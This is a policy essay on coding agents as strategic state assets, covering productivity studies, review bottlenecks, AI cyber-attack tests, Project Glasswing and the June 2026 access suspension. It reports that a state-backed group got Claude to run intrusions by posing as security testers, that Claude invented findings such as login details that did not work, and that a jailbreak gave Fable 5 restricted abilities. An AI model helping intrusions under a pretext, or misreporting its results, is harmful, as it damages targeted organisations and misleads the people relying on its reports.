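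Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This lowers their main estimate to 1.46 times. The gain was only about 12% in the first month, and most of it came with months of use. Its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

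The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the engineers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. An agency that wants to use agents to modernize its oldest systems should probably expect a gain closer to 12%, except on jobs as well defined as the Bun port.

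The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, because total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages. They found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, with no extra rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, that did find 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Either way, reviewers spend more effort on each AI-written change and have more changes to review.

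These results come from a company that paid for unlimited use of the tools, had many new repositories and pushed hard for adoption. He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound on what a typical firm would see. As use grew, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

A pull request can be merged without becoming part of a product that anyone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines both stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and records of their AI use. It compares developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, before and after the adoption date. Autocomplete raised coding activity, measured in commits (saved changes), by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But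 projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. Coding activity therefore reached 2.8 times its earlier level while releases reached 1.3 times theirs, or about a fifth more releases for each doubling of coding activity.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Releases may catch up later, since autonomous agents are recent and a product can take months to finish. Such delays are less likely to explain the flat usage. Some of the new apps may appeal to few people.

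### The bottleneck arithmetic

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why a large gain in one stage can shrink so much by the end. If coding takes a fraction p of a project and becomes k times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Take a project of 100 days, 40 of them coding and 60 spent on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing, getting approval and installing. Agents that code ten times faster cut the 40 days to 4. The project now takes 64 days, which makes it 1.56 times faster. Infinitely fast coding would still leave 60 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 1.67.

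The gain shrinks if more code requires more review. If review took 10 of the 60 days and that time doubles, as the load on each reviewer did at He and colleagues' company, the project takes 74 days and the gain falls to 1.35 times. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as it produced more code. It now has Claude review every proposed change before merging. Anthropic tested this reviewer on its own history and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

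The same arithmetic applies to building better agents. If half of a laboratory's training cost comes from a process that agents can make 52 times more efficient, and the other half from one they cannot improve, total efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the unimproved half accounts for nearly all the cost.

Amdahl's law assumes that the other 60 days stay fixed, but they may shrink, because agents can write tests and draft specifications, and an organisation can redesign its approvals. He and colleagues compare the present with the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised around them. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort was only 0.25 in their data, which means that when AI effort becomes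 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 2.5%. So far, cheaper AI work has done little to remove the need for people at later stages of development.

### What a lead is worth

Exponential growth alone does not change how many months ahead the leader is. Suppose that two countries' best agents both double their time horizons every four months, and that one country is six months behind. When the leader's agents reach 12 hours, the follower's are at a little over 4. A year later the figures are 96 and 34. The gap has grown from about 8 hours to 62, but the follower will still reach 96 hours six months after the leader did.

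Whether the lead widens by itself depends on the strength of the feedback loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a laboratory below the threshold finds progress harder as its algorithms improve, so a follower with the same staff and chips gains ground. Above the threshold, each advance makes the next one easier, and the leader pulls away even from a rival with equal resources. They warn that small differences in skill between companies could then become large differences in power, with Anthropic or the US government, for example, holding capabilities vastly superior to anyone else's. The best estimates put the loop below the threshold, so a head start today probably doesn't guarantee dominance. But a state that waits for proof that the loop has passed the threshold would get that proof only after its rival had begun to accelerate.

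A lead can also persist because better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips and data that help train better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this commercial loop already operates within AI firms. Their 15% threshold leaves it out, so a company could stay ahead through spending even if its agents contributed little to research. A government could try to offset that advantage by paying for computing power itself. This would not work if the leader's advantage came from its agents.

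For ordinary government software, the quality of the agents may matter less than it appears. In the 100-day project, a country whose agents code five times faster finishes in 68 days, and one whose agents code ten times faster finishes in 64. The first country would finish sooner than the second if it cut the 60 days of other work to 45, for a total of 53. A state with second-best agents and quick, competent testing could therefore produce working software sooner than a state with the best agents and a slow approval process.

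This reasoning does not hold for jobs that have no slow second stage. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses Mythos Preview to search important software for security flaws, the model found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck then became patching flaws rather than finding them. Defenders have to wait for the patches, but an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it at once.

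## Why would a state treat the agents as strategic?

A state might want software-development agents because they can write the software it needs, or because they can find the holes in everyone else's. Both reasons appear in the case for treating agents as strategic, which has four premises:

1. Armed forces and governments run on software that they struggle to produce.
2. Agents turn computing power into software labour.
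3. The skill that writes code also finds and exploits flaws in it.
4. A lead in agents lasts long enough, and a state can keep the agents from others well enough, to matter.

Different people argue for different parts of this. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, have documented problems with defence software. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security summary of a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that agents would make cyber operations depend much less on skilled staff. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, link hacking ability to coding ability. Fewer people explicitly defend the claim about a lead, but some policies depend on it. For instance, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes most sense if they could not soon get something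 similar elsewhere.

### Defence software arrives late

Almost every system the US Department of Defense uses depends on software, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). The department has long struggled to get software that arrives on schedule, does what its users need, resists attack and can change quickly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, requested the study. Studies of the problem go back at least 30 years, and an appendix lists 37 of them.

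Late software can do serious harm in war. The study's committee points to Ukraine and Gaza, where quick changes to the software in drones, command systems and logistics proved critical on the battlefield. It also says that simple bugs in military systems can survive until combat, because an enemy may not try to break a weapon for years, while attackers on the internet probe commercial software every day.

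The need is real, at least in the one department the committee studied, but it is less clear that agents would meet it, because the committee mostly blames things other than a shortage of code. Feedback from users can take years to reach the developers. Contracts have penalised or forbidden designs that prepare for requirements not yet in the official programme. Secrecy rules can stop developers from seeing what the software is for or testing it on realistic data. An agent would face the same rules, and someone would also have to approve it for the classified network. The committee does mention trouble attracting talented developers, which agents might relieve.

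Agents could help with some of the remedies too. The committee wants the department to use programming languages such as Rust, which rule out many common memory errors, and to use more formal verification, which proves mathematically that code behaves as specified. Rewriting an old program in Rust is the kind of well-defined job that agents managed in the Bun port, and software can check a formal proof. But the committee expects much of the improvement to come from buying software differently, which a defence ministry could do without agents. It bases this expectation on programmes such as the Air Force's Kessel Run, which adopted the short development cycles of commercial companies.

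### Labour from a data centre

The claim that agents turn computing power into labour is only partly true for ordinary software. The productivity studies found that coding activity can nearly triple while releases rise by less than a third. Computing power replaces the labour of writing code much more readily than the labour of deciding what to build and checking that it works.

Cyber operations may be different. The *Just Security* article argues that the number of skilled operators often limits what a state can attempt. It cites Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber activity in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the attackers used up their initial technical resources. Agents would loosen that limit because a state could run many copies in parallel. The article focuses on agents that could run a campaign that now takes tens of experienced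 hackers several months and at least a million dollars. In March 2026, it cautiously extrapolated that such agents might be feasible before the end of the decade. The White House already seemed interested, and its cyber strategy that month promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption.

The best public evidence is an operation Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing.

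Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort, an intelligence service with few good operators could run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff as it could by hand.

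One reason to discount these figures is that Anthropic produced them from its own records. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reports doubts about how autonomous the operation was. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators, like the bank's programmer, had to review its results. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, so it seems to have saved labour without gaining much new technique.

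Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could see the activity and intervene. Over ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations, but by then some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

### The same skill writes code and breaks it

When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described the model as general-purpose and attributed its hacking ability to its "level of coding capability". The company claimed that only the most skilled humans were still better at finding and exploiting software flaws. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI similarly sees cyberattack ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a company that sets out only to improve a model's programming will probably also improve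 its hacking, and will then have to rely on refusals and monitoring to keep customers from using the model to hack.

In the simpler of AISI's two kinds of test, a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. The harder kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack in sequence. Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges from start to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second to complete a simulated attack on a company's network.

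AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this is a new, faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the 4.7-month figure is for an 80% success rate. At that same level of reliability, OpenAI's agents barely improved in 2026 on its researchers' everyday tasks. One likely reason for the contrast is that success in a cyber test is easy to check.

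These tests are easier than attacking a well-run organisation, because the ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and AISI does not penalise a model for setting off alerts. A model that sets off many alerts could therefore get full marks on a range but be caught early in a real attack. Several experts interviewed or quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think that established controls can contain much of the danger. Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, recommends limiting what agents may do and monitoring them for unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin called it "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how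 the takeover would work or survive a response from law enforcement. These doubts count against the most extreme forecasts, but much less against the narrower claim that good coding agents can find exploitable flaws.

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Project Glasswing tested that narrower claim on real software. Anthropic launched the project with about 50 partners, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Among the early results, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

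Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real, although Anthropic (2026) notes that the 94% includes flaws already reported and others the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list.

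| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch and not every reported flaw needs one. Still, some maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

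The flaws are also less serious on average than Claude's ratings suggest. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own figures from May also show a gap. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers agreed that 62% were. A count of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings should probably be reduced by about 40%.

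Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed only 202. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained earlier that there was "something fishy about the data". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But neither writer denies that AI finds real flaws. Thousands of flaws remain after subtracting false alarms and inflated ratings, which is enough to show that coding skill and the ability to find flaws go together.

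### Senator Warner's claim

The most alarming public statement about Mythos has much weaker support. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as his source. The NSA declined to comment, and no agency had publicly confirmed the claim when IBTimes UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

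An unnamed US official gave a more modest account to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* also describes a controlled exercise in which the NSA probed its own networks, and traces the viral story of an AI break-in to a misreading of Warner's words.

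Finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, especially on a network with guards, logs and no internet connection. The official's version also fits better with what Mythos did elsewhere. It is still worrying if true, because the government works hard to protect these systems. But no results have been published, so Warner's sentence should carry very little weight in an argument about policy.

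### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from the public. On 30 April, Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models, noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. On that measure, Anthropic's lead over the public had lasted 23 days. The restriction may have achieved a bit more than this, since OpenAI kept a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved security partners, according to R&D World. But Anthropic expected many companies to match Mythos Preview soon.

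A lead over a rival state is different from a lead over other American companies. In AISI's 2025 tests, the best closed models were 6 to 10 months ahead of open-weight ones, and the gap was narrower in later tests. AISI warns that these results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. So a state that keeps its best agents to itself can probably expect a lead of months, though how many is quite uncertain.

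A lead of a few months could still be worth having, because a state may keep what it gains after the lead ends. Patches stay in place after attackers catch up, and a state keeps the documents it has stolen. In the 2025 espionage campaign, there were also signs that the group had handed its continuing access to other teams for later use. The value of a short lead therefore depends on how much its holder can do in that time. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws in one release, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software have not patched most of the flaws reported to them, even after much longer.

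Hardware gives a state a better chance of denying agents to others. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that the most capable models need extremely expensive, specialised machines. He was responding to the fear that a model might copy itself across the internet, but the same fact makes stolen weights much less useful to a criminal gang. The need for such machines would not stop a large state that has them, and most discussions of strategic technology are about rivals of that kind.

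### Objections and replies

Governments treat electricity as strategic, so agents can be strategic even if, as some people argue, they are a similar general-purpose technology. Governments protect the grid and worry about who supplies the fuel, though they don't try to stop other countries from having power stations. People who make the comparison expect nearly every organisation to use agents, and think a country gains more by spreading them through its economy than by guarding them. This works well for agents that write payroll systems, and if hacking ability is a by-product of programming ability, a state cannot restrict hacking ability without restricting a lot of programming ability too. That is an argument against export controls, but it does little to weaken the other reasons for calling agents an asset. The comparison also fails for supply, because very few companies can train a frontier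 model, while many companies in many countries can generate the same electricity.

A second group of critics accepts that agents write code quickly but argues that review, approval and deployment limit their value to a state. The National Academies' findings strongly support this for defence software, and the Glasswing backlog supports it for security fixes. For attack and defence, though, slow review makes agents matter more, because defenders have to deal with a whole list of flaws while an attacker may need only one of them.

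The backlog also depends a lot on who owns the code. In three weeks, companies using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched under Glasswing by November. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but an organisation with paid staff and authority over its own code can apparently fix more flaws with a weaker model than volunteers can with a stronger one.

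The most serious objection to treating agents as a security matter is that it can keep them from the people who defend networks. When the June directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift it. In their letter, quoted in Finley's article for the Associated Press, they described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the restriction deprived defenders of a useful tool while adversaries could turn to other models.

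Supporters of restriction can answer that Glasswing was itself a restriction and gave defenders the tool before attackers had it. This is a fair reply for the 200 or so organisations admitted, but a weaker one for regional utilities, hospitals and small open-source projects, which the *Just Security* article describes as disproportionately vulnerable because they already struggle with basic security. Access to a better model might not help them much anyway, because they probably need people and money to fix flaws more than they need another way to find them. The widely used open-source tool cURL, for example, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after a flood of poor AI-generated ones.

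### Which premises carry the conclusion

The premises do not all have to hold, because treating the agents as "strategic" can lead to several policies, and each depends on different premises. Buying agents to produce government software depends on the need for software and the supply of machine labour. The need is well documented and the labour is real, but much of that labour will be wasted until ministries change how they buy, test and approve software.

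The case for buying agents for defence rests on much weaker assumptions, and it doesn't require anyone to be ahead. If coding agents find exploitable flaws and other states will have such agents, a government has to find the flaws in its own systems first. The evidence for this is good, even after discounting Anthropic's numbers and ignoring Warner's. The faster the ability spreads, the more urgent this defence becomes.

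Export bans and secrecy require a lasting lead that others cannot get around, and this is the weakest premise. A public rival appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview, and the need for machines to run such models mainly holds back those who would not have competed with a major state anyway. Denial can at best delay rivals, so its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. The US executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. At their pace since May, open-source maintainers would patch about 100 flaws in 30 days, and the backlog is more than 4,000.

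## What happens when users lose access?

When a government blocks a rival's access to an agent, existing users elsewhere may lose access too. The harm depends on how much they rely on the agent and how soon they can replace it. An outage is an inconvenience for an agency that only uses an agent to tidy its code, but an agency that can no longer maintain a tax system without the agent, and cannot soon get a similar one elsewhere, is strategically dependent on the supplier.

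### How use becomes dependence

Few companies can train a frontier model, and the leading ones are mostly American. An agency can sign contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI in case one of them fails or changes its terms. But having both contracts gives it little protection against the US government, which can give orders to both companies.

Changing models also takes longer than changing a setting. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for companies affected by the June 2026 suspension, advises them to check internal policies, promises to customers, limits on data handling, validation procedures and industry rules before they move work to another model. A start-up might finish these checks in an afternoon, but a bank or a ministry could need weeks unless it had done them in advance.

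The loss of human skill is harder to see. At the software company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as agents did more of the coding, so there may be code that no employee has read. If the company lost access to the agents, its engineers could still program, but they would know less about the code they had to fix.

These conditions make a user vulnerable, but someone must also be able to cut off access. That is much easier with a hosted model than with open weights on the user's own machines.

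### Chokepoints and surveillance

Political scientists had a theory of this kind of power before coding agents existed. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new users join the hub that most others already use and the biggest hubs are often the most efficient. Businesses build these hubs to make money, but a state with legal authority over one can use it for political ends.

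A state can use a hub against others in two ways. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else, is the power to collect information that passes through the hub. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel it to act.

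Farrell and Newman test the theory on two networks. The United States and its allies, when they agreed, could use SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, both to obtain information and to cut off other countries. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies without its allies' consent, but it had no institutions for cutting off another country.

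A hosted agent's endpoint can be used both to cut off a customer and to inspect its code, because the agent stops without the endpoint and the code passes through it. Zero data retention reduces the exposure, but Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and stop attacks. That is a good reason to keep the data, but it leaves Anthropic holding a month of customers' work, which a government might demand to see.

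The theory only partly fits agents. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, while a programmer gains much less from other people's use of the same model. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their argument. Agents seem to fall between SWIFT and those commodities, because customers can switch more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT but have only a handful of comparable suppliers. Since the US government has authority over most of those suppliers, it is a more serious chokepoint than any one company.

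Companies can use the same kind of power. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage" over others. By that definition, a cut-off is a weapon only if someone uses their position to gain leverage, so a supplier that withdraws a dangerous product and wants nothing in return does not qualify.

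### The June 2026 suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June 2026, soon after launching both, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

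The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. For example, if a chip company in Texas needs a licence to send information about a controlled process to India, it also needs one to explain that process to an engineer from India. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic mentions no such exception in its account of the June order.

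This idea fits hosted models less well, because the engineer in Texas learns how the process works, whereas a Fable 5 user gets answers but never receives the weights. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The US government has other powers over AI companies, but this one took effect the same day.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no way to verify its users' nationality. Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem for software agents, since an agent may run overnight for a team whose members come from several countries. Greenberg Traurig warns that if a company's internal tools call a model automatically, use of those tools by foreign employees or contractors could count as a deemed export.

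The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, which the government said a trusted partner had found. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. The government worried that the jailbreak gave Fable 5's users the abilities of Mythos.

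Anthropic disputed this. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic also argued that no company can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all frontier releases.

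Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and its description may have been a little too mild. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Defenders also write such code to prove that a flaw is real, so the report doesn't settle whether Anthropic understated the finding. Anthropic's broader complaint seems stronger. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The government's letter fell far short of that standard, because it gave no details and took a public product away from everyone within hours.

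Access returned in stages. From 26 June, Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to about 100 government-approved organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Customers using it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry waited a little longer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

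The fix was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and that government researchers tested it. The classifier took less than three weeks to build, so a narrower order, such as one giving Anthropic a short deadline to block the technique, might have worked as well. But officials may not have known on 12 June how narrow the problem was.

Public accounts of the suspension describe who lost access much better than what work stopped. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure gives little indication of how many relied on it. The models were new, so few customers could have built much around them, and older Anthropic models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. The most exposed customers were probably those whose software adopted the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised companies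 to search for model names, aliases and fallback rules that might still direct requests to Fable 5. Some companies may not have known they were using it.

The restored product was also slightly different. When the classifier blocks a request, the user of the harness gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Some harmless work may also go to Opus 4.8, because the blocked technique resembles ordinary debugging. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse, but such complaints are common after any model change and are weak evidence.

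The June suspension was therefore a mild test of strategic dependence. It showed that the US government can stop a hosted agent worldwide in an evening, but not what would happen to users who had relied on a model for years and had no similar alternative. The government also demanded nothing from the foreign users it cut off, so the order used a chokepoint but did not fit Drezner's definition very well. An allied government would still have learned that a dispute it had no part in could end its access.

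### When companies cut off customers

Companies had been withdrawing access for their own reasons well before June.

| Cut-off | Who lost access | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | Companies mostly owned by firms in China or other countries Anthropic does not serve | Other suppliers, open-weight models |
| Anthropic's harness block, January 2026 | Subscribers who ran Claude through another company's harness | Claude Code, or the same harness at pay-per-use prices |
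| US order, June 2026 | Everyone, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older Anthropic models, other suppliers |
| OpenAI's notice to Cursor, August 2026 | Cursor's users, for new OpenAI models; the full cut-off never happened | Existing OpenAI models, other suppliers |

The ownership rule covers companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where Anthropic does not sell, wherever those companies operate. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent therefore lost access, while a locally owned competitor did not. Anthropic could apply this rule without shutting out everyone else because company ownership records are much easier to check than the nationality of each person who types a prompt. Customers can also refuse to use a product, as Alibaba did when it banned Claude Code.

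The harness block affected people who used Anthropic's flat-rate subscriptions with open harnesses such as OpenCode. They had to give up the model, give up the harness, or pay for each use, which can cost a heavy user far more than a subscription. A model company can still change the terms on which it serves users of an open harness.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its users can choose among several companies' models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

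OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to a lack of trust in SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk. OpenAI claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI and Musk had also been fighting in court, so commercial and personal rivalry may have played a part, but the worry about distillation was reasonable.

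According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), Cursor's users could install OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor, choose another company's model, or connect their own OpenAI account. The last option would not work for cloud agents, background agents or automations, so it would have preserved chats with a programmer at the keyboard but not the work that agents do unattended.

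Cursor itself depended little on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at 5%. Tom's Guide reports this as a share of model traffic, while Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports it as a share of customers. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Although OpenAI's overall share was small, some teams may have used only its models.

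OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that the agreement adds protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

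OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre space to OpenAI. The episode looks more like the bargaining Drezner describes than the June order does, since OpenAI threatened to withhold its models and ended up with stronger protections. But SpaceX gained access to Astra, and a supplier with a 5% share is hardly a chokepoint, so it is difficult to say which side had the advantage.

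The threat still caused harm. OpenAI had stopped providing new models under the old contract, so Cursor could not offer Astra under that contract until December, about three months after OpenAI began releasing the model. If time horizons double every four months, a customer whose models stay frozen for three months falls behind by a factor of about 1.7. A supplier can cause this kind of loss without cutting off access to existing models, and users may hardly notice.

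### What an 18-day cut-off costs

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 changes to its software in a 30-day month, and agents make 600 of them, or 20 a day. If the agency loses access to its agents for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, and has no substitute, it makes 18 × 20 = 360 fewer changes.

If the agency has a substitute running after six days, and the substitute is 70% as productive, it loses 120 changes in those six days. For the other 12 days it loses 30% of 20 changes, or six a day, which adds 72. The total is 192. In general, the loss is

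L = a × [s + (1 − q) × (D − s)]

where a is the number of changes agents normally make each day, D is the length of the cut-off in days, s is the number of days needed to switch, and q is the substitute's productivity as a fraction of the original's.

| Days to switch | Substitute's productivity | Lost in 18 days | Lost in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | – | 360 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 70% | 192 | 1,164 |
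| 1 | 70% | 122 | 1,094 |
| 6 | 90% | 144 | 468 |

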